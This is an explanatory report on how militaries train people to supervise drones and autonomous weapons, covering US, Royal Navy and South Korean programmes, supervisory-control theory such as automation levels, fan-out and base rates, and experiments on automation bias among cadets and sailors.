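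*US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) warned that merging two missile-crew jobs would double each soldier's mental workload in a community already close to burnout, though "double" is a commentator's estimate rather than a measurement. The Army was about to combine the job of running fire-control stations, which is mostly computer work, with that of running launchers, which is mostly mechanical. The article was more positive about the 15X, because one person can both fly and maintain most small drones, whereas the retired Shadow, a larger aircraft, had needed separate specialists. But the 15X course now emphasizes large drones, for which the case for merging is weaker.

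### A skill for any occupation

The U.S. Marine Corps has gone further towards general training. Under its *APPROVED TRAINING REQUIREMENTS FOR SMALL UNMANNED AERIAL SYSTEMS*, a Marine of any occupation can become an attack drone operator. The Marine first certifies as a basic operator of unarmed drones, then takes a course of 15 training days, or 120 hours. At the 1st Marine Division's schools in California, a typical day of the *Attack Drone Operators Course* combines classroom lessons, simulator practice and live flights. The pilot steers these first-person-view drones using video from a camera on the nose.

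The U.S. Marine Corps' *GUIDANCE FOR THE FIELDING OF THE NEROS ARCHER*, which covers one such drone, sets light entry requirements: a medical form and a self-paced online module on operating in designated airspace. Preparing the warhead is a separate qualification that takes five days. According to DroneXL (2026), instructors need both certificates, ten more days of training, and substantial simulator and flight time. A Marine could therefore go from basic operator to instructor in 30 training days plus practice. That is fast enough to increase the number of instructors quickly, but the first ones will have very little experience to pass on.

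The Marine Corps wanted to field drones and train their operators quickly. It had no first-person-view drones in service in October 2025 and 3,500 by May 2026, according to Ceder (2026) in *Marine Corps fields 3,500 first-person view attack drones*. Before the new courses began, only 19 operators and five instructors had been certified, through two competitions, according to Seapower's *Marine Corps Launches New Drone Training Program*. The Corps then aimed to use seven regional hubs to certify operators across all its infantry, reconnaissance and littoral combat units by May 2026, according to Jamison (2026) in *Marine Corps Unveils Drone Training Initiative*. Lieutenant General Benjamin Watson, who heads Marine training, called the courses pilot programmes that would let the Corps check everything from entry requirements to certification standards.

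The Corps has since created a Robotics Integration Group to keep the seven hubs from teaching different courses. According to DVIDS's *TECOM establishes Marine Corps Robotics Integration Group and Counter Drone Team*, two specialist teams test equipment and tactics, one for attack drones and the other for defence against them. The group turns their findings into standard lessons and certificates, which the hubs deliver. General training therefore still depends on a small core of specialists, who write the lessons but do not have to deploy with every unit.

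The Army runs something similar at Fort Rucker, Alabama. Army Times (2025) reported on the first three-week advanced course, whose 28 students included infantry soldiers, scouts, drone operators and repairers. Captain Rachel Martin had built it from scratch in 90 days so that units could start their own basic qualification programmes. A year later, the course included 12 live strikes, up from five, and a new final tactical exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Rucker’s Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course ramps up tactical drone training*. More live practice should make soldiers better at hitting targets. Keeping control of a weapon also requires practice at recognising a bad target and calling off the attack, which a count of strikes does not measure.

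The US Air Force made flying large drones a separate career for officers more than a decade ago, but it now has to decide who should direct its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets it is developing to accompany crewed fighters. It set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how to use them. If the fighter pilot directs the jets, supervising them becomes an extra task for someone who is already flying and fighting, the arrangement Brown rejected for the Special Forces. A specialist on the ground would relieve the pilot of that task, but would depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

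### Training the people who give the orders

Some courses train leaders, because a well-trained operator can do little about a badly planned mission. In February 2026 the Army began testing the Robotic Autonomous Systems Leader Tactics Course at Fort Benning, Georgia. It is for officers from first lieutenant to major and for senior sergeants. *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026) describes three weeks in which students study ground robots, then small drones, then leadership and ethics. At the end of each week they plan an operation as if they commanded a unit with robots attached. In the first exercise, an instructor plays an enemy who adapts to their plan.

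Students learn the limitations of the machines and how terrain, weather and radio conditions affect them. A commander needs this knowledge to choose an area and time where the software is likely to work. The ethics discussion is also welcome, although it shares the third week with other subjects and a final exercise. The Marine Corps' equivalent for leaders lasts two days, according to DroneXL, and covers how to fit drones into a plan of manoeuvre and fire support. Two days is enough to explain what a drone can do for a unit but leaves little time to cover how it fails.

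The Army will also give a small group of officers, its new 49B artificial intelligence specialists, graduate-level training in building and deploying AI systems. Slayton (2026) reports in *Army creates new AI-focused career field for officers* that the Army expects these officers to field battlefield robots and oversee their use, improve logistics, and speed up decisions.

### The Royal Navy's autonomous squadron

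The Royal Navy commissioned its 1st Autonomous Squadron at Portsmouth on 5 November 2026. Bahtic (2026), in *Royal Navy establishes first autonomous squadron as hybrid fleet takes shape*, reports that it has about 180 people, the same as a Type 23 frigate, split into two watches so it can operate around the clock. At the ceremony, sailors in a control hub manoeuvred two types of boat, Kraken and Rattler, around the harbour. The squadron takes over from Project Beehive, an earlier programme that planned to buy 20 uncrewed vessels. If it receives all 20, it will have about nine people for each uncrewed boat, presumably including mechanics and headquarters staff.

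Bahtic's account does not mention a separate trade for these sailors or explain how the navy selects and trains them. Without one, a sailor might spend two years in the squadron and then return to a frigate, and the squadron would lose that experience. The US Navy created the RW rating to solve this problem. The frigate, however, would gain someone who understands drone boats, which is useful because the Royal Navy wants its crewed and uncrewed vessels to fight together. Commander Helen Coxon, who leads the squadron, said its sailors were still "building the skills, the tactics and the confidence" to operate the boats on the front line.

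In *First Sea Lord Speech at RUSI*, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Royal Navy, proposed training the whole service through a combination of real, simulated and computer-generated exercises, because sailors can practise much of modern combat only in simulation. Simulation is particularly well suited to training people to supervise drone boats. An instructor can cut the link to a simulated boat or mislabel a trawler as often as necessary without endangering anyone.

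In the same speech, Jenkins called for the navy to take more risk and "ruthlessly remove unnecessary regulations" that delay new equipment. *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reports that in September, two months before the squadron's commissioning, the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that work was still continuing with the Defence Maritime Regulator on how to regulate and classify these vessels. He said all of the navy's autonomous vessels already operate within Defence Maritime Regulations, which he described as a health, safety and environmental framework. Such rules can help prevent collisions, but they are not designed to settle who may approve an attack.

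South Korea's army has tried to recruit people who already have relevant skills. An older, undated report, KBS World's *Armee will auf Drohnen-Steuerung spezialisierte Soldaten wählen*, describes a plan to recruit 64 conscripts to operate and maintain drones, when only officers and non-commissioned officers could fly them. Applicants needed at least a year's study of drones or uncrewed aircraft, or a licence to fly ultralight aircraft. This reduces training but does little to keep expertise, because conscripts leave after a fixed term.

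### What each approach keeps

| Force | Role | Entry route | Course length | Systems | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army special operations | 390A robotics technician | Serving members of special operations units | 19 weeks | Robots that the technicians build, program and repair | Yes, manages kinetic payloads |
| US Army | 15X drone specialist | Recruits, and soldiers from other jobs | 15 weeks | Small to large drones | Not spelled out; the course includes first-person-view drones |
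| US Army | Advanced lethality course graduate | Soldiers from various occupations | 3 weeks | Tactical drones | Yes, 12 live strikes in training |
| US Marine Corps | Attack drone operator | Any occupation, after basic certification | 15 training days | First-person-view drones | Yes; preparing warheads is a separate qualification |
| Royal Navy | Member of the 1st Autonomous Squadron | Not published | Not published | Kraken and Rattler boats | Not published |
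| South Korean army | Drone conscript (older plan) | Prior study or a pilot's licence | Not reported | Drones | Not reported |

Permanent jobs keep expertise better than temporary assignments do. The best support for this comes from commanders who lost trained people under the old arrangement, and not only in drone work. Military Times' *US Army transfers 600 enlisted soldiers to Space Operations Branch* (2026) gives almost the same account as the Navy did in 2024. The Army used to borrow enlisted soldiers for space work and then send them back to their own branches, where their experience was often wasted. It has now given more than 600 of them, chosen from nearly 3,000 applicants, a permanent occupation in space operations.

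The problem is probably real, since the Navy and the Army's space and special operations commands all report it. But commanders who are asking for a new branch have a strong incentive to emphasize the old system's drawbacks, and none of these accounts includes figures on how many skilled people left. The new careers are also too recent to show whether people will stay. The 390A requires only a three-year commitment, and a soldier who can build a drone that navigates by itself has attractive options outside the Army.

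Short courses spread the skill faster. The best evidence for this comes from the Marine Corps, which built a training system in a few months while its drones went from none to thousands. But the number of drones in service shows only that the Corps needs operators, and a certificate shows only that a Marine could fly a drone at the end of the course. Marines then return to their main jobs, and the skill may fade without regular practice. Neither supporters of short courses nor supporters of specialist operators have published a comparison of the mistakes the two groups make when supervising the same machine.

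The choice between a short course and a specialist probably depends on what the machine does alone. Someone who steers a small attack drone by camera selects the target and follows it to the end, so a three-week course can cover much of the work if the Marine or soldier already knows the rules for using force. An operator supervising six boats has to judge whether the software is right about things that nobody is watching closely. This requires knowing the software and practising with its failures, which favours a specialist. As software takes over more of the small drone's flight, its operator's job will become more like supervising the boats, and courses built around piloting will cover less of what the operator needs to know.

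The Army is doing both. Every recruit gets a basic introduction to drones, while 15X soldiers fly and repair them as their job and 390A technicians advise on how to use and adapt them. In *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*, Patrick Tucker (2026) reported that the Special Forces' training chief believes autonomy on the battlefield demands more than drone pilots and mechanics. A cheaper way to combine the two approaches is to keep track of people who already have the skill. In *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition*, Terrill (2026) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, planned to recruit about 100 drone pilots and create a standing registry of operators from all the services. A registry could help commanders find good pilots, but it would not give those pilots time to practise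 or a reason to stay.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon may soon impose a common approach on the services. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", the powers that usually belong to a service such as the Army or Navy. Each service will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

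A team called Project Agincourt has a year to build the command. Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed boats and aircraft. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set a series of dates:

- 4 December 2026: send implementation guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields and ratings for robotics
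- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's proposed powers, including its powers to buy equipment
- 7 January 2027: nominate the first permanent commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin work

The new command requires a change in the law, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

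Nothing public shows whether the Pentagon issued the direction on career fields by 4 December, or what it ordered. The wording would allow the Pentagon to tell every service to create an occupation like the RW, or to leave the Marine Corps free to train any Marine and only require it to record who has qualified. The Pentagon could also set a minimum standard for anyone who supervises an armed machine. At present, a Marine with a few weeks of training and a technician with 19 weeks can both count as trained operators, so an outsider can learn little from the term about what either can do. The memo's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and does not mention the people who will operate them.

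## Theory: what makes supervising automation difficult

If the Pentagon sets a minimum standard for people who supervise armed machines, it will need to know how supervisors fail. Engineers and psychologists have worked on this since the 1970s, mostly with chemical plants, aircraft and undersea robots, and have produced a handful of models simple enough to work through by hand. These models can identify jobs that nobody could do well, but not predict how often a particular sailor will make a mistake.

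### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely and introduced a scale that engineers still use to describe how much a computer does.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole task |
| 2 | The computer offers options |
| 3 | The computer offers options and suggests one |
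| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to carry it out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and carries it out unless the human stops it in time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether to inform the human |
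| 10 | The computer decides and acts without the human |

On this scale, the human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6.

A single number for the level of automation poorly describes a machine that does several things. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. The table applies this division to two weapons described earlier and to a hypothetical armed patrol boat.

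| Function | MQ-9 Reaper | Semi-autonomous patrol boat | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Mostly manual: the crew points the cameras | High: software runs the sensors | High |
| Analysis | Mostly manual: the crew interprets the video | High: software labels each vessel | High |
| Decision | Manual | Manual: the operator selects the target | High: the gun fires unless a sailor halts it |
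| Action | Partly automated: the crew releases a missile that steers itself | High: software aims the weapon | High |

The Pentagon's categories depend mainly on the decision row, so the boat counts as semi-autonomous even though software does nearly everything else. If that software has labelled a trawler as a missile boat, the operator can follow the rules and still make the wrong decision.

The scale is more useful for describing machines than for predicting what people will do with them. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real life.

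### The ironies of automation

Automation usually makes an operator's job easier, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that it can make the job harder when the operator matters most. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. Automation also takes over the routine work that would have prepared the operator for the hard cases.

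Physical skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. This loss matters because operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom lessons do not replace that practice. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their staff had gained by running them manually, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. The Navy may face the same problem as recruits replace the experienced sailors who first filled the RW rating.

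An operator also needs to know what the machine is doing now. Bainbridge noted that people running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A sailor who suddenly has to take control of a boat doesn't have that time and must act on whatever is on the display.

People are bad at watching for trouble. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect trouble instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined very high responsibility with "very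 little to do".

When a computer weighs more factors, more quickly, than a person can, the operator cannot check its reasoning step by step and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Yet the designers may have brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for that decision. Bainbridge called this kind of supervision "an impossible task". The argument applies strongly to Phalanx, whose operator has seconds to judge a fast-moving radar track. It is weaker when the operator has evidence that the software lacks. For example, a sailor who knows that a fishing fleet left port that morning can question the software's label without understanding how the software chose it.

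Bainbridge also proposed remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers could make machines fail obviously, because a control system that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. If a failure requires a response within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

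Weapons that seem alike can differ in how long their operators can safely wait before firing. A patrol boat crew with a doubtful contact can usually hold fire with little risk. When a missile is ten seconds from a warship, holding fire is dangerous, and a sailor can add little to the automatic response in that time. Training is therefore worth more on the patrol boat, where the crew has time to use it.

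Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge supported parts of this argument with experiments but had no data on weapons. The argument is also weaker for systems that often need manual intervention, because their operators get regular practice.

### Situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley gave the best-known account of how people lose situation awareness when they watch a task instead of doing it. She defined situation awareness as perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A sailor may see that a contact has a "hostile" label without understanding that the boat's camera is pointing into the sun. Another may understand this but not foresee that the contact will be within range in two minutes.

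Too much work or too little can cause the loss. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain that tasks compete for a busy operator's attention, while an idle operator becomes bored and complacent. Reducing the number of boats an overloaded sailor supervises may therefore help at first but do harm later, during a quiet watch.

Adding automation does not always reduce an operator's awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which workload was lower and awareness higher when the computer chose among the options, although performance was only slightly better. Performance was significantly worse when human and computer generated the options together than when either did so alone. This is a reason for caution about human-machine teaming, at least where both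 partners propose targets, though a laboratory control task differs greatly from a patrol.

Awareness, trust and workload also affect one another during a mission. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a simulation in which an AI system gains authority as trust and shared awareness grow, and loses it as the surroundings become more uncertain. In their hypothetical case, a human and an AI spend an hour weighing the likely civilian harm from a cyber attack on a coastal city's air defences. Trust and authority rise for about 30 minutes. Trust then collapses faster than the oversight rules can reduce the AI's authority, and that authority drops abruptly.

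An operator in that position would get most of the work back at the worst moment, much as Bainbridge feared. But Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and weights themselves, so the simulation shows only that such a collapse is possible under their rules. In one printed equation, workload falls as the human does more by hand, which contradicts their description of automation as reducing workload.

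### How many boats one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derived it from how much of an operator's attention one robot uses. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore its performance to that level.

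Suppose that each patrol boat can run unattended for 150 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the sailor's time. One boat's cycle lasts 180 seconds and uses 30 of them, or a sixth of the sailor's attention, so six boats use all of it. In general, a machine uses IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, and fan-out is that fraction turned upside down:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1 = 150/30 + 1 = 6

On these invented figures, the sailor from the earlier example can keep up with at most six boats, provided that no two need help at the same time. Six boats leave no time for a radio call or a second look at a contact. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four boats would keep this sailor busy 67% of the time, and five would raise that to 83%.

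Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time, WT. A boat may have to wait because the sailor is helping another one, since people can solve only one complex problem at a time. It may also wait because the sailor has not noticed that it needs help, which can take anything from seconds to minutes. With 20 seconds of waiting per interaction, the result changes:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 150/(30 + 20) + 1 = 4

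In their simulation of four drones, waiting time cut predicted capacity by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness was the main cause.

With a fan-out of four, the sailor has two boats too many. The commander could assign the extra boats to someone else, or the developer could bring the fan-out back to six by either extending neglect time to 250 seconds or shortening each interaction to ten seconds. Ten seconds may be enough to approve a change of route, but it is hardly enough to decide whether a vessel is a trawler.

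Averages also don't show the effect of one difficult case. Suppose the six boats are in perfect rotation when one link drops, and the sailor spends four minutes on it instead of 30 seconds. Each of the other five boats then waits an extra three and a half minutes for attention, and one of them could mislabel a fishing vessel in that time.

A high fan-out can be misleading for another reason. Olsen and Goodrich note that designers can lengthen neglect time by slowing a robot down. In their example, a robot stops when it meets an obstacle, which makes the problem easy to see. A boat that has mislabelled a trawler may keep sailing normally, so a neglect time based on navigation would be too long for supervising its judgement about targets. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead use activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. An armed boat might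 do so for an hour, but it may be unwise to leave it unwatched for that long.

### Rare targets and rare errors

An operator also has to decide how much to trust the machine. Two calculations, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, show why experience alone is a poor guide.

Suppose 1,000 craft pass through the patrol area and ten are hostile. The software detects 95% of hostile craft and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. It will flag 9.5 hostile craft on average (95% of ten) and 49.5 harmless ones (5% of 990). The chance that an alert is right is therefore:

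9.5/(9.5 + 49.5) = 0.16, or about 16%

About five alerts in six are wrong, even though the software detects 95% of hostile craft, because harmless craft outnumber hostile ones by 99 to one. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of correct alerts only to 49%. If 100 of the 1,000 craft were hostile, 68% of the original software's alerts would be correct. A sailor who learned to trust the alerts in a war zone could therefore be badly wrong to trust them on a peacetime patrol.

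Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as far as its reliability in the situation warrants. Here a sailor would need to doubt the alerts but rely on the system when it flags nothing, since only about one in 1,900 unflagged craft is hostile. This is hard to keep up. A sailor who approves every alert would authorise attacks on about 50 harmless craft, and one who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real threat.

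The other calculation concerns training. Suppose the software makes a wrong recommendation once in 1,000 times, and a trainee sees 200 recommendations during the course. The chance of meeting at least one error is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.18, or about 18%

In a class of 100, about 82 trainees would graduate without having seen the machine fail. Each would need to see about 3,000 recommendations to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Improving the software makes this problem worse, which is Bainbridge's final irony. With one error in 10,000 recommendations, only about 2% of trainees would see one.

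Instructors therefore have to plant errors. Bainbridge recommended simulating unlikely events known to the trainer but not the trainee, while accepting that unimagined faults cannot be simulated. Ten planted errors among 200 recommendations would give every trainee some practice, but they would also make errors seem 50 times as common as they are. Trainees could come to reject good advice, so instructors should tell them the real error rate afterwards. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate in live use, because operators would stop trusting it. Whether planted errors improve performance is a question for experiments.

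### What the models leave out

Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as an upper limit for identical vehicles that work independently, but six boats under the same jammer are not independent. If all six need help at once and the sailor spends 30 seconds on each, the sixth waits 150 seconds. If the jammer cuts the links completely, the sailor cannot help any of them, and fan-out is no longer a meaningful measure.

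Errors can also occur together. Suppose a second system with the same detection and false-alarm rates checks every alert in the first calculation. If its errors are unrelated to the first system's, about 78% of the craft that both flag will be hostile, but if both run the same software on the same camera feed, the figure may stay at 16%. The sailor may therefore learn very little from two boats agreeing. Errors can also cluster in time, so software that averages one error per 1,000 recommendations may run well for months and then make dozens on one foggy afternoon.

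Fan-out formulas usually don't account for operator fatigue. If fatigue lengthens each interaction from 30 seconds to 45 and the wait stays at 20 seconds, the sailor's fan-out falls from 4 to 3.3, so four boats that were manageable at the start of a watch may be too many by the end.

The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* criticises the older formulas as too optimistic because neglect time mixes what a robot can do with how a human behaves. It adds that the formulas cover only an operator who deals with robots one at a time. An operator who can send one order to six boats at once might supervise more than the formulas allow, but a mistaken order would reach all six.

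For a weapon, the most serious omission is the enemy, who can deliberately change the numbers. Hostile craft disguised as fishing boats would be harder to detect. If detection fell from 95% to 50%, half of these craft would pass without an alert, and only about 9% of alerts would be right. Decoys could add false alarms and lengthen the queue for the sailor's attention. If decoys and jamming together cut neglect time from 150 seconds to 60, with interaction and waiting times unchanged, fan-out would fall from four boats to about two.

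## Experiments: whether operators catch errors, and whether training helps

To test whether people notice a machine's mistakes, researchers give them a task and an automated adviser, make the adviser wrong at moments only the researchers know about, and count how often people go along with it. They look most often for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation, or its silence, instead of checking other evidence. A sailor with this bias might approve an attack on a mislabelled trawler, which is an error of commission, or miss a real attacker because the software raised no alert, which is an error of omission. People can also reject correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

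Students took part in most of the older experiments. Since 2025, researchers have published several experiments with cadets and one with serving specialists, who did a task similar to their real job.

### Following wrong advice

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. The designers needed to know how much a computer should help choose which missile to redirect. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested this on 64 undergraduates with printed sheets instead of a working program. Each student had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz, which six others failed.

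The students chose a missile for a target that had just appeared, using a table of the missiles that could reach it and the time left to decide. In one of two trials, they also saw the computer's ranking of three missiles. Half the students received intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong, but overall they were no more accurate. Those with a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those with a right one (p = 0.024). That figure should be treated with some caution because Cummings and Guerlain used a test meant for paired answers, although each student appears to have seen only one of the two kinds of ranking. In response to the result, the researchers sensibly left the recommendation out of their next prototype, in which the computer would find the missiles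 that could do the job and the controller would choose among them. A patrol boat's display could similarly show each contact's image, course and identification signal without labelling any of them "hostile", though the sailor would probably take longer over each contact.

Cummings and Guerlain describe a similar pattern among pilots in a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Pilots who had a computer's advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show pilots the state of the aircraft instead of telling them what to do.

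That conclusion may be too strict, because an imperfect aid can still help on balance. Suppose, for illustration, that unaided operators are right 80% of the time, that good advice raises this to 95% and that bad advice lowers it to 50%. Good advice then adds 15 percentage points and bad advice subtracts 30, so the aid raises average accuracy as long as it is wrong less than a third of the time. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally. A commander might reject an aid that raises it if bad advice mostly leads to attacks on fishing boats and good advice mostly saves time.

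In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues asked people to plan a missile strike and found that they used the automation significantly more often when they were short of time. The participants' way of solving the problem did not change to a statistically significant degree.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to random advice from a robot. The experimenters reminded participants beforehand that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemy and half as civilian. One image reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant could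 change the answer and then chose whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last online figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Holbrook and colleagues also report that people were less likely to change a correct answer. If so, accuracy should not have fallen below about 45%, unless participants were initially less accurate in the trials where the robot disagreed. Even a fall to 45% would be a large drop.

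It is less clear that changing an answer was unreasonable. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and if their errors are unrelated, the chance that it is the robot is:

(0.80 × 0.28)/(0.80 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.72) = 0.61, or 61%

Given that belief, the participant should switch. The mistake is the belief, because participants had no evidence that the robot was good at the task. They never learned which answers were correct, and the robot had told them it could be wrong. Even so, online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

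The robot's agreement was as random as its disagreement, yet participants who heard it agree became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. A commander who asks a sailor how sure they are may therefore get an answer that reflects the software's output more than the sailor's own observations.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of those with a plain machine that displayed its view in a text box. They were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

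Holbrook and colleagues scripted the robots, so better AI does not make their findings out of date. The greater weakness is that participants had only their memory to rely on once the mark had gone, whereas a sailor with a doubtful contact can look at the radar, query an identification signal or ask someone. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military target identification.

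### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave people advice they could check themselves. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. They had either ten or seven seconds per aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Cadets could then keep or change their answer.

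The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022 for a study by Horowitz and Kahn. In the easier rounds, where all the features were at least partly visible, cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to be shares of all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. A statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice gives a more useful estimate of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

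The two groups did not differ in how often they failed to follow correct advice, about 45% for both, which Kahn and colleagues read as a sign that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. Much of the 45% seems to have a simpler explanation, because the analysis appears to include cadets who were right from the start, received matching advice and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 trials if none were excluded, and the published total is 516. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

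The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the public changed theirs equally often in both cases. Calibrated trust should work the way the cadets' did when people have only a label to go on. But this also means that a misleading label could do real damage, and in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

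Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Knowledge of and experience with AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in their model, which gives some reason to doubt the explanation. The groups also differed before they received any advice. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have less reason to stick to their answer. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the model cannot adjust for every difference between the public and people who applied to West Point or took the survey for course credit.

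Other groups have trusted AI advice both too little and too much. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* reports that 57 master's students in computer science tended to disagree with advice on cyber threats when it came from AI. Expertise in machine learning made no difference, although those who knew more about security were more likely to agree with the advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, despite their professional knowledge.

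### Advice on a choice with no right answer

Operators and commanders also face choices that sensor data can't settle. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation with an adviser, either a humanoid robot or a person. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians. After the cadets answered again, the adviser recommended the opposite option, which spared the civilians but raised total deaths from about four million to six million.

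About half of the cadets changed their choice after the initial advice (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person). Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended up back where they started. Some might have changed their minds only because they were asked again, and the experiment had no group without advice to show how many. But the pattern suggests that cadets gave a lot of weight to whichever consideration they heard last. A staff officer who decides what the software recommends, and in what order, could therefore influence a commander's decision without appearing to make it.

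### Navy specialists on a night without sleep

The closest experiment to a Robotics Warfare Specialist's job comes from the Naval Health Research Center in San Diego. It studied sailors' search of sonar images, collected by uncrewed vehicles scanning the seabed, for objects that might be mines or other threats. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel formally trained for this work, using sonar data from practice missions with artificial targets added.

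Each participant did four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep or caffeine. In three of them, software drew a dashed circle around anything it classified as a target, and the participant accepted or rejected each circle. The other session, one of the two held in the daytime, had no circles. The software reproduced the faults of systems already in service, so it missed some targets and circled some harmless objects.

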